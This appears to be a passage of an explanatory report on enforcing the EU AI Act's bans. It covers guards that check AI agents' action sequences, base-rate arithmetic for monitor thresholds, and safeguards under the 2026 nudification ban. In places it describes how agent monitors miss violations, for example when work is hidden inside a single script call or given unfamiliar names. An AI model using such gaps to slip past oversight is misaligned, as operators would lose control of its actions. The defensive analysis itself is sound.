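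VIGIL, a 2026 system, checks sequences of an agent's actions. A language model translates written instructions for the agent's tools into rules, and a conventional logic solver then checks each run against them. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other approaches on 152 recorded runs of office, operations and engineering tasks. These approaches included Progent, which restricts an agent to a list of permitted calls.

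| System | Basis of the decision | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Rules on the sequence | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | Rules on each proposed action | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | List of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | A model's reading of the whole run | 48 | 5 |

The advantage of sequence rules depends on the kind of violation. On another test set, where most violations were visible in a single call, VIGIL, AgentSpec and the judge each caught 96% to 100% of the violations. The Antwerp case is more like the 152 runs because its violation is spread over several calls.

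AgentSpec may also be more capable than the table suggests. In Wang and colleagues' definition, a rule's conditions can depend on the whole path so far, so a programmer could write a history check by hand. Li and colleagues treat AgentSpec as checking one pending action at a time, and its low score may partly reflect how they set it up.

VIGIL added an average of 4.38 seconds to a run, of which the check itself took 0.27 seconds. Nearly all the rest was spent translating the instructions into rules, which an operator could generate once and reuse. The translation also caused false alarms. In one case, the model left out the word "bulk" when translating a restriction on bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

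Some of the missed violations happened inside scripts, which is a serious weakness in detecting face scraping. If the Antwerp agent wrote one program to download the pictures, compute the templates and fill the index, VIGIL would record only one call, "run build_finder.py". An operator could add a single-action rule to hold any script that uses a face-recognition library. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running scripts in a closed environment that reports each operation to the guard as a separate step, though they consider this an open engineering problem.

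Outside the test set, Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of tool packages from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which were for real violations. An agent's run can include thousands of steps, and a guard can make an error at any of them.

*Soteria* (2026) combines checks on each call with formal verification of the agent's plan. It had no violations in five rounds of airline customer-service tasks, but its score on a measure combining useful work with rule-following was not clearly different from AgentSpec's, despite the stricter checking.

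All these results come from teams testing their own systems. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that each enforcement system comes with its own benchmark, and that most of the tests concern security attacks. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how well a rule against face scraping would work.

### Removing the capability

An operator can avoid most of these difficulties, such as defining "untargeted" or keeping a perfect log, by removing the tool a prohibited action would need. If the Antwerp agent has no function for computing face templates, it can still crawl sites, download images and blur faces, but it can't make the faces searchable by identity.

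Microsoft took this approach to another practice in 2022, when it announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face-analysis service. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work began to apply more than two years later. Withdrawing a function also removes its lawful uses, such as the medical and safety uses that Article 5 permits. If face templates were withdrawn, the film studio and the owner of the phone would lose them along with the events company.

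Broad restrictions can disrupt harmless work. Progent's lists of permitted calls rejected at least one call in 47 of the 80 harmless runs, because the written policies rarely named every safe command. Removing one clearly defined function should cause much less disruption than allowing only the calls someone thought to list.

Removal works best when the capability is a separate function. A general-purpose model that can describe a photograph can probably also guess the mood of the person in it, and it has no separate setting to turn that off. An agent that can run code and install software might find a free face-recognition library and use it because that is the obvious way to finish the task, so the operator would have to restrict installations too.

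### Contract limits and classifiers in US defence work

Customers with lawful uses for a capability rarely accept its removal. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the US defence department, which now uses the name Department of War, with models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes both contract terms and technical checks. The limits come from US law and OpenAI's policies, not from Article 5.

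The contract allows "all lawful purposes", with limits. A clause that OpenAI announced on 2 March provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers tracking people with commercially bought personal information, such as location records from a data broker. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

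The department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI's safeguards include classifiers that the company runs and updates. OpenAI claims that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI staff with security clearances are also involved.

The words "intentionally" and, in a related clause, "deliberate" make purpose part of the test. A classifier might well detect an agent matching thousands of bought location records to names, but it would have more trouble establishing whether the people named were Americans, and whether the analyst was looking for them or came across them while pursuing a foreign suspect. OpenAI does not state in its account how often the classifiers err, or whether they stop a suspicious action or only record it.

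The Intercept (2026) criticised OpenAI for offering no proof that the limits would hold. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that US governments have stretched "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes, so a contract tied to lawful use may permit more than it appears to. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. That would not help if present law is already too permissive, as Transformer argues. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but by then the surveillance would already have happened.

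## False positives, false negatives and where to set the threshold

A guard produces a false positive when it flags a permitted case and a false negative when it lets a prohibited one through. An operator can usually reduce one kind of mistake by moving the guard's threshold, but only by accepting more of the other. The right threshold depends on how rare prohibited cases are and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

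### Measuring both mistakes

Three ratios describe how well a guard does:

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of prohibited cases that the guard flags. The remainder is its miss rate.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of permitted cases that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are correct.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate mean little separately, because a guard can catch every violation by flagging everything or avoid all false positives by flagging nothing. In a part of *Poly-Guard* based on Meta's workplace policies, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged no permitted cases but caught only 0.2% of the violations. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 88.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 41.3% of the permitted cases. The larger version caught 83.1% and wrongly flagged 13.6%.

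The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers choose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one guard blocked harmful requests 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than harmless ones written to look suspicious. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1.5% on standard chemistry questions and 26% on expert-level ones. A guard that works well for a call centre might therefore do badly at a company that makes drowsiness alarms, where nearly every legitimate request involves employees' faces.

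### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all screened cases that are prohibited. If π is the base rate, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all cases that the guard flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose a provider screens 10 million requests, 100 of which are prohibited, using a guard with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The 100 is an assumption, since there appears to be no reliable base rate for Article 5 practices. The guard correctly flags 95 prohibited requests, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 permitted ones. Its precision is 95 / 10,095, or 0.94%, which means that more than 99 in 100 flags are wrong.

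Catching the other five requests would barely raise precision, which would still be just under 1%. For half the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 105,000. But if 1% of the requests were prohibited, the existing guard would have a precision of about 91%.

Security engineers have long called this problem the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats an example from the security researcher Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a case, only about one in 100 people who test positive is ill. For the same reason, the paper's detector for malicious computer commands produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected.

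*HALLMARK* (2026) measured how the base rate affects tools that look for invented citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations were fake, only 4% of the flags from the model GPT-5.1 would be correct. The tools ranked the same at every base rate, because the ranking depends on the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate. An operator can therefore use a published test to choose between guards, but not to predict what share of flags will be correct.

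Even a test that allows for the base rate can overstate how often a monitor's alerts will be correct. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents, 8.1% of which misbehaved. A language model acting as judge had 95.4% sensitivity and a 5.6% false-positive rate, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one agent in 1,000 misbehaved, about 1.7% of its alerts would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to the Anthropic system that would have refused 0.05% of traffic. On 10 million requests, that is 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the requests were dangerous, 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes even if the system caught all 100.

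### Adding a second stage

A second, more careful check can remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose it keeps 90% of the provider's correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones:

| | Prohibited requests flagged, out of 100 | Permitted requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.94% |
| Both stages | About 86 | About 200 | About 30% |

The provider now has about 286 flags to handle instead of 10,095. But overall sensitivity falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the guard misses about 14 or 15 prohibited requests instead of five.

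This works only if the second stage rejects 98% of the first stage's wrong flags. If a provider measured the 2% error rate on ordinary traffic, the real rate could be much higher, because the requests that the first stage wrongly flags are harder than average. Both stages might well wrongly flag "Rank these staff by how many stressed customers they spoke to". If the second stage kept half the wrong flags, 5,000 would remain and precision would be about 1.7%.

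The two stages together catch more prohibited requests when they miss the same ones. Suppose the first stage misses five of the 100 prohibited requests, and the second would miss ten if it examined them all. If the first stage's five misses are among those ten, the two stages together catch 90. If the stages miss entirely different requests, they catch 85.

An operator can also flag a case when either stage detects a problem, instead of requiring both to. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested this design on a safety task involving images and text. The first stage alone had 88.0% sensitivity and a 2.6% false-positive rate. Adding the second stage raised these to 92.3% and 4.3%, but the second stage had to examine 58.1% of the requests. Shared misses matter much more in this design, because a second stage that misses the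 same requests as the first adds processing and false positives without catching anything new.

Combining two different kinds of guard should reduce the mistakes they share. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe with two separate classifier models. On attempted attacks, the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a classifier's. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data.

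### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that a request is prohibited, B the cost of blocking a permitted request, and M the cost of missing a prohibited one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it is a mistake only if the request is permitted. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is therefore the better choice when (1 − p)B is less than pM, which rearranges to:

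p > B / (B + M)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrong block, the operator should block whenever p exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. That means blocking many requests that are probably innocent. In the example above, a flag from the first stage alone is correct 0.94% of the time, so on average it falls just below the threshold. A flag that survives both stages is correct about 30% of the time, which is well above it. If a miss did only nine times as much harm as a wrong block, the threshold would be 10%.

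The rule needs a true probability, and a guard's score usually isn't one. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of prohibited and permitted examples gives a request a score of 0.91. If that score is accurate for the training mix, the odds that the request is prohibited are about 10 to 1. In traffic where one request in 100,000 is prohibited, the odds fall to about 10 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.01%. *Poly-Guard* leaves guards' scores out of its comparisons partly because nobody has shown that they are reliable probabilities. An operator has to check the scores against labelled cases from its own traffic.

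The harm from each kind of mistake is also harder to quantify than it looks in the formula. Neither letting a company score its employees' moods nor refusing a lawful request for a summary has a market price, so it is hard to say how much worse the first is. An operator that picks a threshold still makes that judgment implicitly. Blocking only when the probability of a prohibited use is above 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to defend for a practice that the law bans outright.

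Once an operator has chosen a threshold, it should compare guards at that threshold rather than by their average accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that models detected unsafe text more accurately overall when they wrote out their reasoning. But at the very low false-positive rates that a busy service needs, often below 1%, they caught more of it when they answered directly.

### Errors that build up over many steps

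A guard that checks every step of an agent's work has many opportunities to make a mistake. If its false-positive rate is f per step and the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly stops a harmless run of n steps at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a guard has a 1% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it will stop about 39% of harmless 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To stop fewer than 1% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per step, or one in 5,000.

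Errors in the same run are rarely independent. A guard that wrongly flags a folder name may do so every time the agent opens that folder, which concentrates the false positives in fewer runs. Depending on how the errors overlap, a 1% false positive rate per step could affect anywhere from 1% to 50% of harmless runs, so the operator should measure the rate for whole runs directly.

A threshold can also be set for whole runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several methods of choosing a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set limit. In the tests, a monitor checked solutions to mathematics problems for wrong answers. Three of the methods generally kept to the limit, although one of them exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on the weaker of two models.

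Repeated checks also give a guard more chances to catch a real violation. If it had a 50% chance of detecting each of the Antwerp agent's five steps, and the chances were independent, it would detect at least one about 97% of the time. Repeated checks don't help if the guard can't recognise face templates under an unfamiliar name, because it would miss them each time.

### What a perfect test result can prove

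A guard that catches all 3,000 prohibited cases in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 independent cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result supports a miss rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For any test with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. One miss in 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

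The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative of real use. If a language model wrote the 3,000 cases by rewording 20 basic requests, they may provide an amount of evidence closer to that from 20 independent cases than from 3,000. With 20 cases and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as 14%.

Prohibited requests are rare, so it is difficult to collect a representative sample of them. If one request in 100,000 is prohibited, a provider would have to review about 300 million real requests to find 3,000 prohibited ones. In practice, it will write most of its test cases itself, and it can't anticipate every way people will phrase a request. Permitted requests are plentiful, so the provider can measure the guard's false-positive rate much more reliably than its miss rate.

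Disagreement over labels also limits how precisely error rates can be measured. Human annotators for *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by AI systems, agreed only moderately, with an agreement coefficient of 0.469. A claimed miss rate of 0.1% means little if people disagree about far more than one label in 1,000.

### Guard models in eleven languages

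Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error for five openly available systems in eleven languages. The systems were a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The harmful cases were hateful statements that contained no slurs or swear words. The harmless ones resembled hate speech but weren't hateful, for example because they quoted an insult in order to condemn it. These are some of the results:

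| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| French | 21.1% | 73.6% | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
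| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

(PolyGuard is a guard model and has nothing to do with the *Poly-Guard* test.)

In English, PolyGuard misses almost no hateful statements but flags most of the harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard makes fewer false positives and more misses. Most of this difference seems to come from where each guard sets its threshold. Sabadin and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold: how often each guard would score a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a harmless one. This was 87% for PolyGuard and 84% for Qwen3Guard, where 50% is no better than guessing. An operator that considered misses very harmful would prefer PolyGuard's settings, and one more worried about refusing harmless requests would prefer Qwen3Guard's.

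No threshold would make either guard work well in Arabic, where both scored 59%. The Arabic cases were clear enough for individual native speakers to classify them with a balanced accuracy of 86%. Moving from a much smaller version of Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average score in nine languages from 65% to 81%, but it raised the Arabic score only from 55% to 59% and didn't improve the Hindi score.

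One error rate can be misleading on its own, as the Hindi results show. The word list and all three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate in Hindi than in almost any other language. A reader who saw only the false positive rates would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers were treated best. The word list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in a different script.

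The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, so these false-positive rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The guard models were also built to judge requests to AI systems, not hate speech. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour, but they tested none of its products.

Some of the differences between languages could be due to chance. If ten languages had the same 10% error rate and a tester used 100 cases in each, the best and worst results would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. A tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language's error rate is ten points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, however, chance could not explain the differences between languages in how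 much hate was missed.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of Article 5. Its test requests, in 13 language settings, are based on rules in AI laws, draft laws and official guidelines. When a prohibited request resembled a routine professional enquiry, PolyGuard caught 21%, Llama Guard 4 caught 16% and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 4%. All three wrongly flagged 2% or less of the permitted requests. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 72% with almost no false positives, but it had the advantage of receiving the relevant rule with each request. On simpler requests, it caught 94% of the prohibited ones and wrongly flagged 27% of the permitted ones.

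PolyGuard therefore flags too much in one test and far too little in the other. Neither result shows how it would handle the supervisor's request to rank her staff by stress. The labels in *BabelSafe* also don't settle what is legal. Five language models supplied them, and people agreed with them 81.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues state that the test does not determine whether anyone has met their legal obligations.

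Evidence from real users is scarcer. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a guard for Polish, found that existing multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of real Polish prompts, even under those guards' own policies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a larger exercise on the built-in safeguards of AI models, found that they tended to perform only slightly worse in languages other than English, though the gap depended on the type of harm. An operator in Warsaw still can't rely on an English test score and has to measure both false positives and false negatives in Polish.

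### Who bears each mistake

A false positive mainly harms the person who made the request. The haulage company can't set up its drowsiness alarm, or the call-centre supervisor waits a day for an ordinary report. A false negative usually harms someone else. The employees whose moods the assistant scores didn't write the request, and the people in a scraped face database may have no connection with the company that built it.

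The supervisor will complain to the operator about a refusal, but an employee who doesn't know that a score exists can't complain about it. An operator that adjusts its guard in response to complaints will therefore tend to allow too much. Developers may face the same pressure. On the social media part of *Poly-Guard*, where half the cases were unsafe, 19 guards had an average precision of 70% but an average sensitivity of only 48%.

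A provider that fears a fine may instead block anything that looks risky, since most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the person refused. An operator that counts only its own losses in the cost rule can set the threshold too high or too low. It should also count the harm to users and to the people whose data they process.

False positives also affect some groups more than others. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that word lists meant to remove pornography also remove harmless material from queer people, sex educators and sex workers. A guard for the ban on biometric categorisation could cause similar harm if it treated words for religions or ethnic groups as suspicious. It would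 then refuse a mosque or a migrants' charity more often than a golf club for the same photo-sorting request.

Raising the threshold for one group also lets through more of the practices that harm people in that group, so it is only a partial remedy. If the guard performs poorly in a language, the operator needs better training data or a different guard.

### Blocking, holding and logging

An operator can also hold a request for review. Suppose a review costs R, including the delay, and the reviewer is always right. Holding the request is then best when R is less than both pM and (1 − p)B. With the earlier costs of 1 and 99 and a review cost of 0.2, the operator should allow requests when p is below about 0.2%, hold them when it is between 0.2% and 80%, and block them when it is above 80%. Reviewers do make mistakes, so holding is somewhat less attractive in practice.

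Under these assumptions, the first stage's flags would be worth reviewing even though fewer than 1% are correct. But at five minutes each, reviewing all 10,095 would take about 840 hours, while reviewing the 286 left after the second stage would take about 24 hours. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 100 cases may also read the next one less carefully. The study of malicious commands recommends accepting many false alarms and employing analysts to review them, which makes sense only with enough analysts.

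*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested software that checks whether face photographs meet the standard for travel documents. One version used two thresholds. It accepted or rejected the clear cases, held the uncertain ones (about 7% of the total) and asked for new photographs. It wrongly rejected only 1.5% of acceptable photographs. It rejected about 80% of faulty ones outright and, judging from the reported figures, held another 15% and accepted about 5%. However, reviewing a possible breach of Article 5 takes much more work than retaking a photograph.

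Holding suits the supervisor's request to rank her staff, because nobody is harmed if the ranking is late or never arrives. It also suits the Antwerp agent, if the guard acts before the agent computes the face templates. A companion app can't hold a reply for a day while the user waits, so its guard has to allow the message, block it or replace it with a neutral one. When a guard handles a language badly, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak it, instead of acting on them automatically.

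Blocking without review is appropriate when a prohibited use is very likely, or when the possible harm is severe and nobody can examine the case in time. Users should be able to challenge a block, since some will be wrong. Logging alone prevents nothing, but it is useful for trying out a new rule, as Anthropic did in its month-long test on real traffic, and for weak signals that matter only if they recur.

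A trial of this kind can reveal false positives, because people can check the flagged cases. It is much worse at revealing misses. In the example of 10 million requests, the first stage missed five, so a random sample of 3,000 unflagged requests would almost certainly contain none of them. The operator would do better to examine requests that scored just below the threshold and requests that a different kind of guard flagged. This would still miss prohibited requests that scored well below the threshold and that the second guard did not flag.

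## The 2026 ban on nudification systems, which makes safeguards part of the legal test

The two newest bans, points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1), cover non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. Unlike the original eight bans as worded, they depend on how well a provider's guard works, at least for general image tools. Two companies could build photo editors on the same model, and only the one with adequate safeguards could sell its product lawfully.

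### The Grok episode

In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to its chatbot, Grok. Users then created sexualised images of real women and girls and shared them on X (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day, as the Hungarian news site 444.hu reports in *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Legislators later chose a narrower term than "sexualised", so the figure doesn't show how many of the images the ban would cover.

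Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the Digital Services Act and data protection law. But as Seck and Maier point out, the Digital Services Act helps only when someone shares an image on an online platform. From 2027, an EU directive on violence against women will make it a crime to produce such material and then make it accessible to the public, but neither the directive nor the Digital Services Act forbids companies from selling the tool.

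X announced restrictions in January. The European Parliament had already called for action against nudification apps in November 2025, and in March it added a ban to its position on a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. Grok was one of many such tools. 444.hu also cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which mapped 181 nudification sites that together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

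### What the two bans cover

Point (ba) applies to material with four features:

- It shows a person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities.
- It is realistic.
- The person is real and identifiable.
- The person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation.

The ban covers images, videos, audio "or similar material", so it can apply to a cloned voice as well as a picture. A new paragraph, 1b, excludes edits to existing intimate material that do not expose more of the intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening a photograph or replacing its background is therefore not manipulation under the ban.

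Point (bb) takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 EU directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the material need not depict an identifiable child. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation from an international network of reporting hotlines, notes that generative tools can produce realistic synthetic material not derived from any existing picture of a child. The exception for defences under national law can cover legitimate testing of a system's compliance as well as police work. A provider planning such tests should first check that its country's law allows them.

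Paragraph 1a then limits when providers and deployers breach these bans. A provider may not supply a system whose **intended purpose** is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material. It also may not supply a **general tool without adequate safeguards** if the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification. A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material. Recital 12, in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirms that accidental generation isn't a breach and that a deployer may use a system without adequate safeguards for lawful work.

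Suppose a company in Lisbon sells a photo editor that changes people's clothes on typed instructions, and has never advertised it for nudity. If a user can upload a photograph of a colleague, type an ordinary sentence and get a prohibited image, and other users can do the same, the outcome is probably both foreseeable and reproducible. Whether the company may sell the editor then depends on its safeguards. If the editor produced such an image only after someone retrained its model on explicit pictures, the company would have a good argument that this took significant technical modification. The law firm Taylor Wessing, which 444.hu quotes, also thinks the ban can cover everyday image generators.

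The user who typed the sentence may not have broken the AI Act, because a deployer's duties under it don't cover purely personal use. William Fry notes that such conduct is still largely a matter for national criminal law. The provider's safeguards are therefore the Act's main protection against the people most likely to misuse the editor.

### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 gives examples of measures a provider could take. In the Lisbon editor, they might work like this:

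| Safeguard | In the photo editor |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The company removes explicit pictures from the training data |
| Refusal training | It trains the model to decline instructions to undress people |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | It adds its own instructions to every request and limits what the model can return |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | An input screen checks the instruction, and perhaps the photograph, before editing starts |
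| Content classification and filtering | An output screen checks the finished picture before the user receives it |
| Usage restrictions | The terms of service forbid the use, and the company closes accounts that breach them |
| Abuse detection | Software looks for patterns, such as an account that keeps rewording a refused request |
| Notice and action | Anyone can report an image or a weakness, and the company responds |

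The recital does not require all eight safeguards, but they serve different purposes. A provider that hosts its own editor has little reason to omit the output screen, because a user can describe a prohibited result in words that an input screen would pass, while the output screen examines the picture itself. Data cleaning reduces what a model can do, even in downloaded copies.

To be adequate, safeguards must align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited material. A provider that buys the best filter on the market meets only the first requirement if the filter works badly in its product. The measures must also be reasonable for the specific system, and the provider must take foreseeable misuse into account, including ways around the safeguards that need no significant technical modification.

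Neither the article nor the recital sets a numerical threshold for how well safeguards must work. Suppose users of the Lisbon editor try to produce prohibited images 2,000 times a month, and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, so 20 succeed. A lawyer for one of the people depicted would cite paragraph 1a, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome. The company's lawyer would cite the recital, which only requires them to "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so the company would be unwise to rely on the softer wording. Still, "reliably" doesn't mean "always", and a rule that allowed no failures would ban every general image tool.

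The state-of-the-art test may settle some cases by comparison. If similar editors stop 99.9% of attempts, a company that stops 99% will have trouble defending its result. Because the state of the art changes, a filter that was good enough at launch may be inadequate two years later if left unchanged.

"Demonstrably" means the provider needs evidence. William Fry recommends that providers keep a documented assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and how they tested them, and a process for acting on reports of misuse. Proving a very low miss rate takes thousands of independent test cases. The exception for compliance tests applies only to point (bb), not point (ba), so once the editor is on sale, employees who try to make it undress a real person probably need that person's explicit consent. They can use invented faces, but those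 tests wouldn't reveal whether the model behaves differently with celebrities, whose pictures it may have been trained on.

Besides preventing misuse, the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. If a forum publishes an instruction that gets past the editor's input screen and someone forwards it to the company, the company has to respond. Even with good filters, its safeguards could be inadequate if nobody reads the complaints inbox. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider distributes the system. The Lisbon company can update its own servers in an afternoon, but a developer that published its model for download can't change the copies people already have.

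### How an image guard could combine the conditions

An output screen for point (ba) could run separate detectors for three of the four features and combine their results.

Exposure is the easiest to define for a machine because recital 12 lists the body parts that count as intimate, and developers can train a classifier to detect them. Sexually explicit activity needs a separate category because a picture can show it without exposing any of those parts.

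**Realism** under the recital depends on whether the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible, lifelike way, "regardless of the realism of the context". A classifier that scores the whole picture as photograph or drawing could therefore misjudge a lifelike person in a painted landscape. The guard should first find the person and then score only that part of the image. The likeness doesn't have to be accurate, so an invented body under a real face can still count as realistic.

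**Identifiability** has the same meaning as in data protection law. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, explains that a face, a name, a location, an online identifier or another distinguishing characteristic can identify someone. A photo editor's guard often doesn't need to work out who the person is, because it can presume that an edited version of an uploaded photograph shows the same identifiable person. A text-only generator has no uploaded photograph, so its guard would have to look for names in the request or compare the output with known faces, and storing known faces creates its own privacy problems.

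For edits, the guard also needs the original picture. It would score exposure in both versions and flag the edit if the score rose or the nature of the activity changed. With only the edited picture, it couldn't tell whether the edit had exposed the body or had only improved the contrast of a photograph that already showed it.

Requiring all the detectors to agree makes the guard more precise but easier to get past. If the detectors for exposure, realism and identifiability each recognise 95% of the cases they should, and their errors are independent, all three will recognise 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The Lisbon company could instead block every output that shows intimate parts, which would catch 95% without requiring it to judge realism, identity or consent. The ban doesn't stop a provider from refusing more than the law requires. But life-drawing teachers and medical illustrators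 would then need a different product. The maker of a general photo editor may well accept that, but a medical imaging company can't.

The guard should check for point (bb) separately. It can't require an identifiable person there, and no record of consent should release the image.

### Consent is not in the picture

Two people could ask an adult-content service for the same edit to the same photograph and get identical images. If the person in the photograph agreed to only one of the edits, only the other would involve prohibited material. Better image classifiers could not distinguish the two images, because consent depends on what that person did before the service made the image.

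Consent must come from the person depicted, so a box that reads "I have permission to use this photo" is not enough, because the uploader is the one who ticks it. Consent must also be specific, so someone who agreed to pose for the original photograph has not agreed to an altered version.

For systems intended to produce intimate material of real people, recital 12 requires means for "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent" that comply with data protection law. A service could send the depicted person a separate link, compare a live video of them with the uploaded photograph, show them the proposed edit and store their answer. Because software can't observe consent directly, the guard would check this record and release the image only if the person had agreed to that edit.

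The record is still only a proxy for consent. A live check gives some assurance that the right person answered, although a convincing generated video might defeat it. It gives almost no assurance that the consent was "freely given", because a threatening partner can stand outside the camera's view. The service would also hold faces, names and intimate images, and a leak could harm the people whose consent it had gathered.

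### Virtual try-on, medical images and cartoons

Recital 12 mentions virtual try-on, medical images and cartoons when it marks out what point (ba) does not cover. They make a useful test of a guard, because each has at least one feature of the prohibited material:

| Case | Intimate parts exposed | Realistic | Identifiable | Does point (ba) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper sees herself in a winter coat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
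| A shopper sees herself in a transparent garment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without her explicit consent |
| A surgeon shows a patient the expected result of breast reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without the patient's explicit consent |
| An anatomy program displays a body that belongs to nobody | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A cartoonist draws a politician naked | Yes | No | Yes | No |

**Virtual try-on** is simple to screen when the clothes cover the listed body parts, so an exposure detector can pass the winter coat without any other check. For the transparent garment, the guard would need to verify that the shopper uploaded a photograph of herself and not of someone else. A shop could avoid this check by showing such items only on a mannequin.

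The same boundary leaves some degrading images outside the ban. Soares mentions AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. If the lingerie covered the listed body parts, point (ba) would not apply, even if the pictures were highly realistic and she strongly objected to them.

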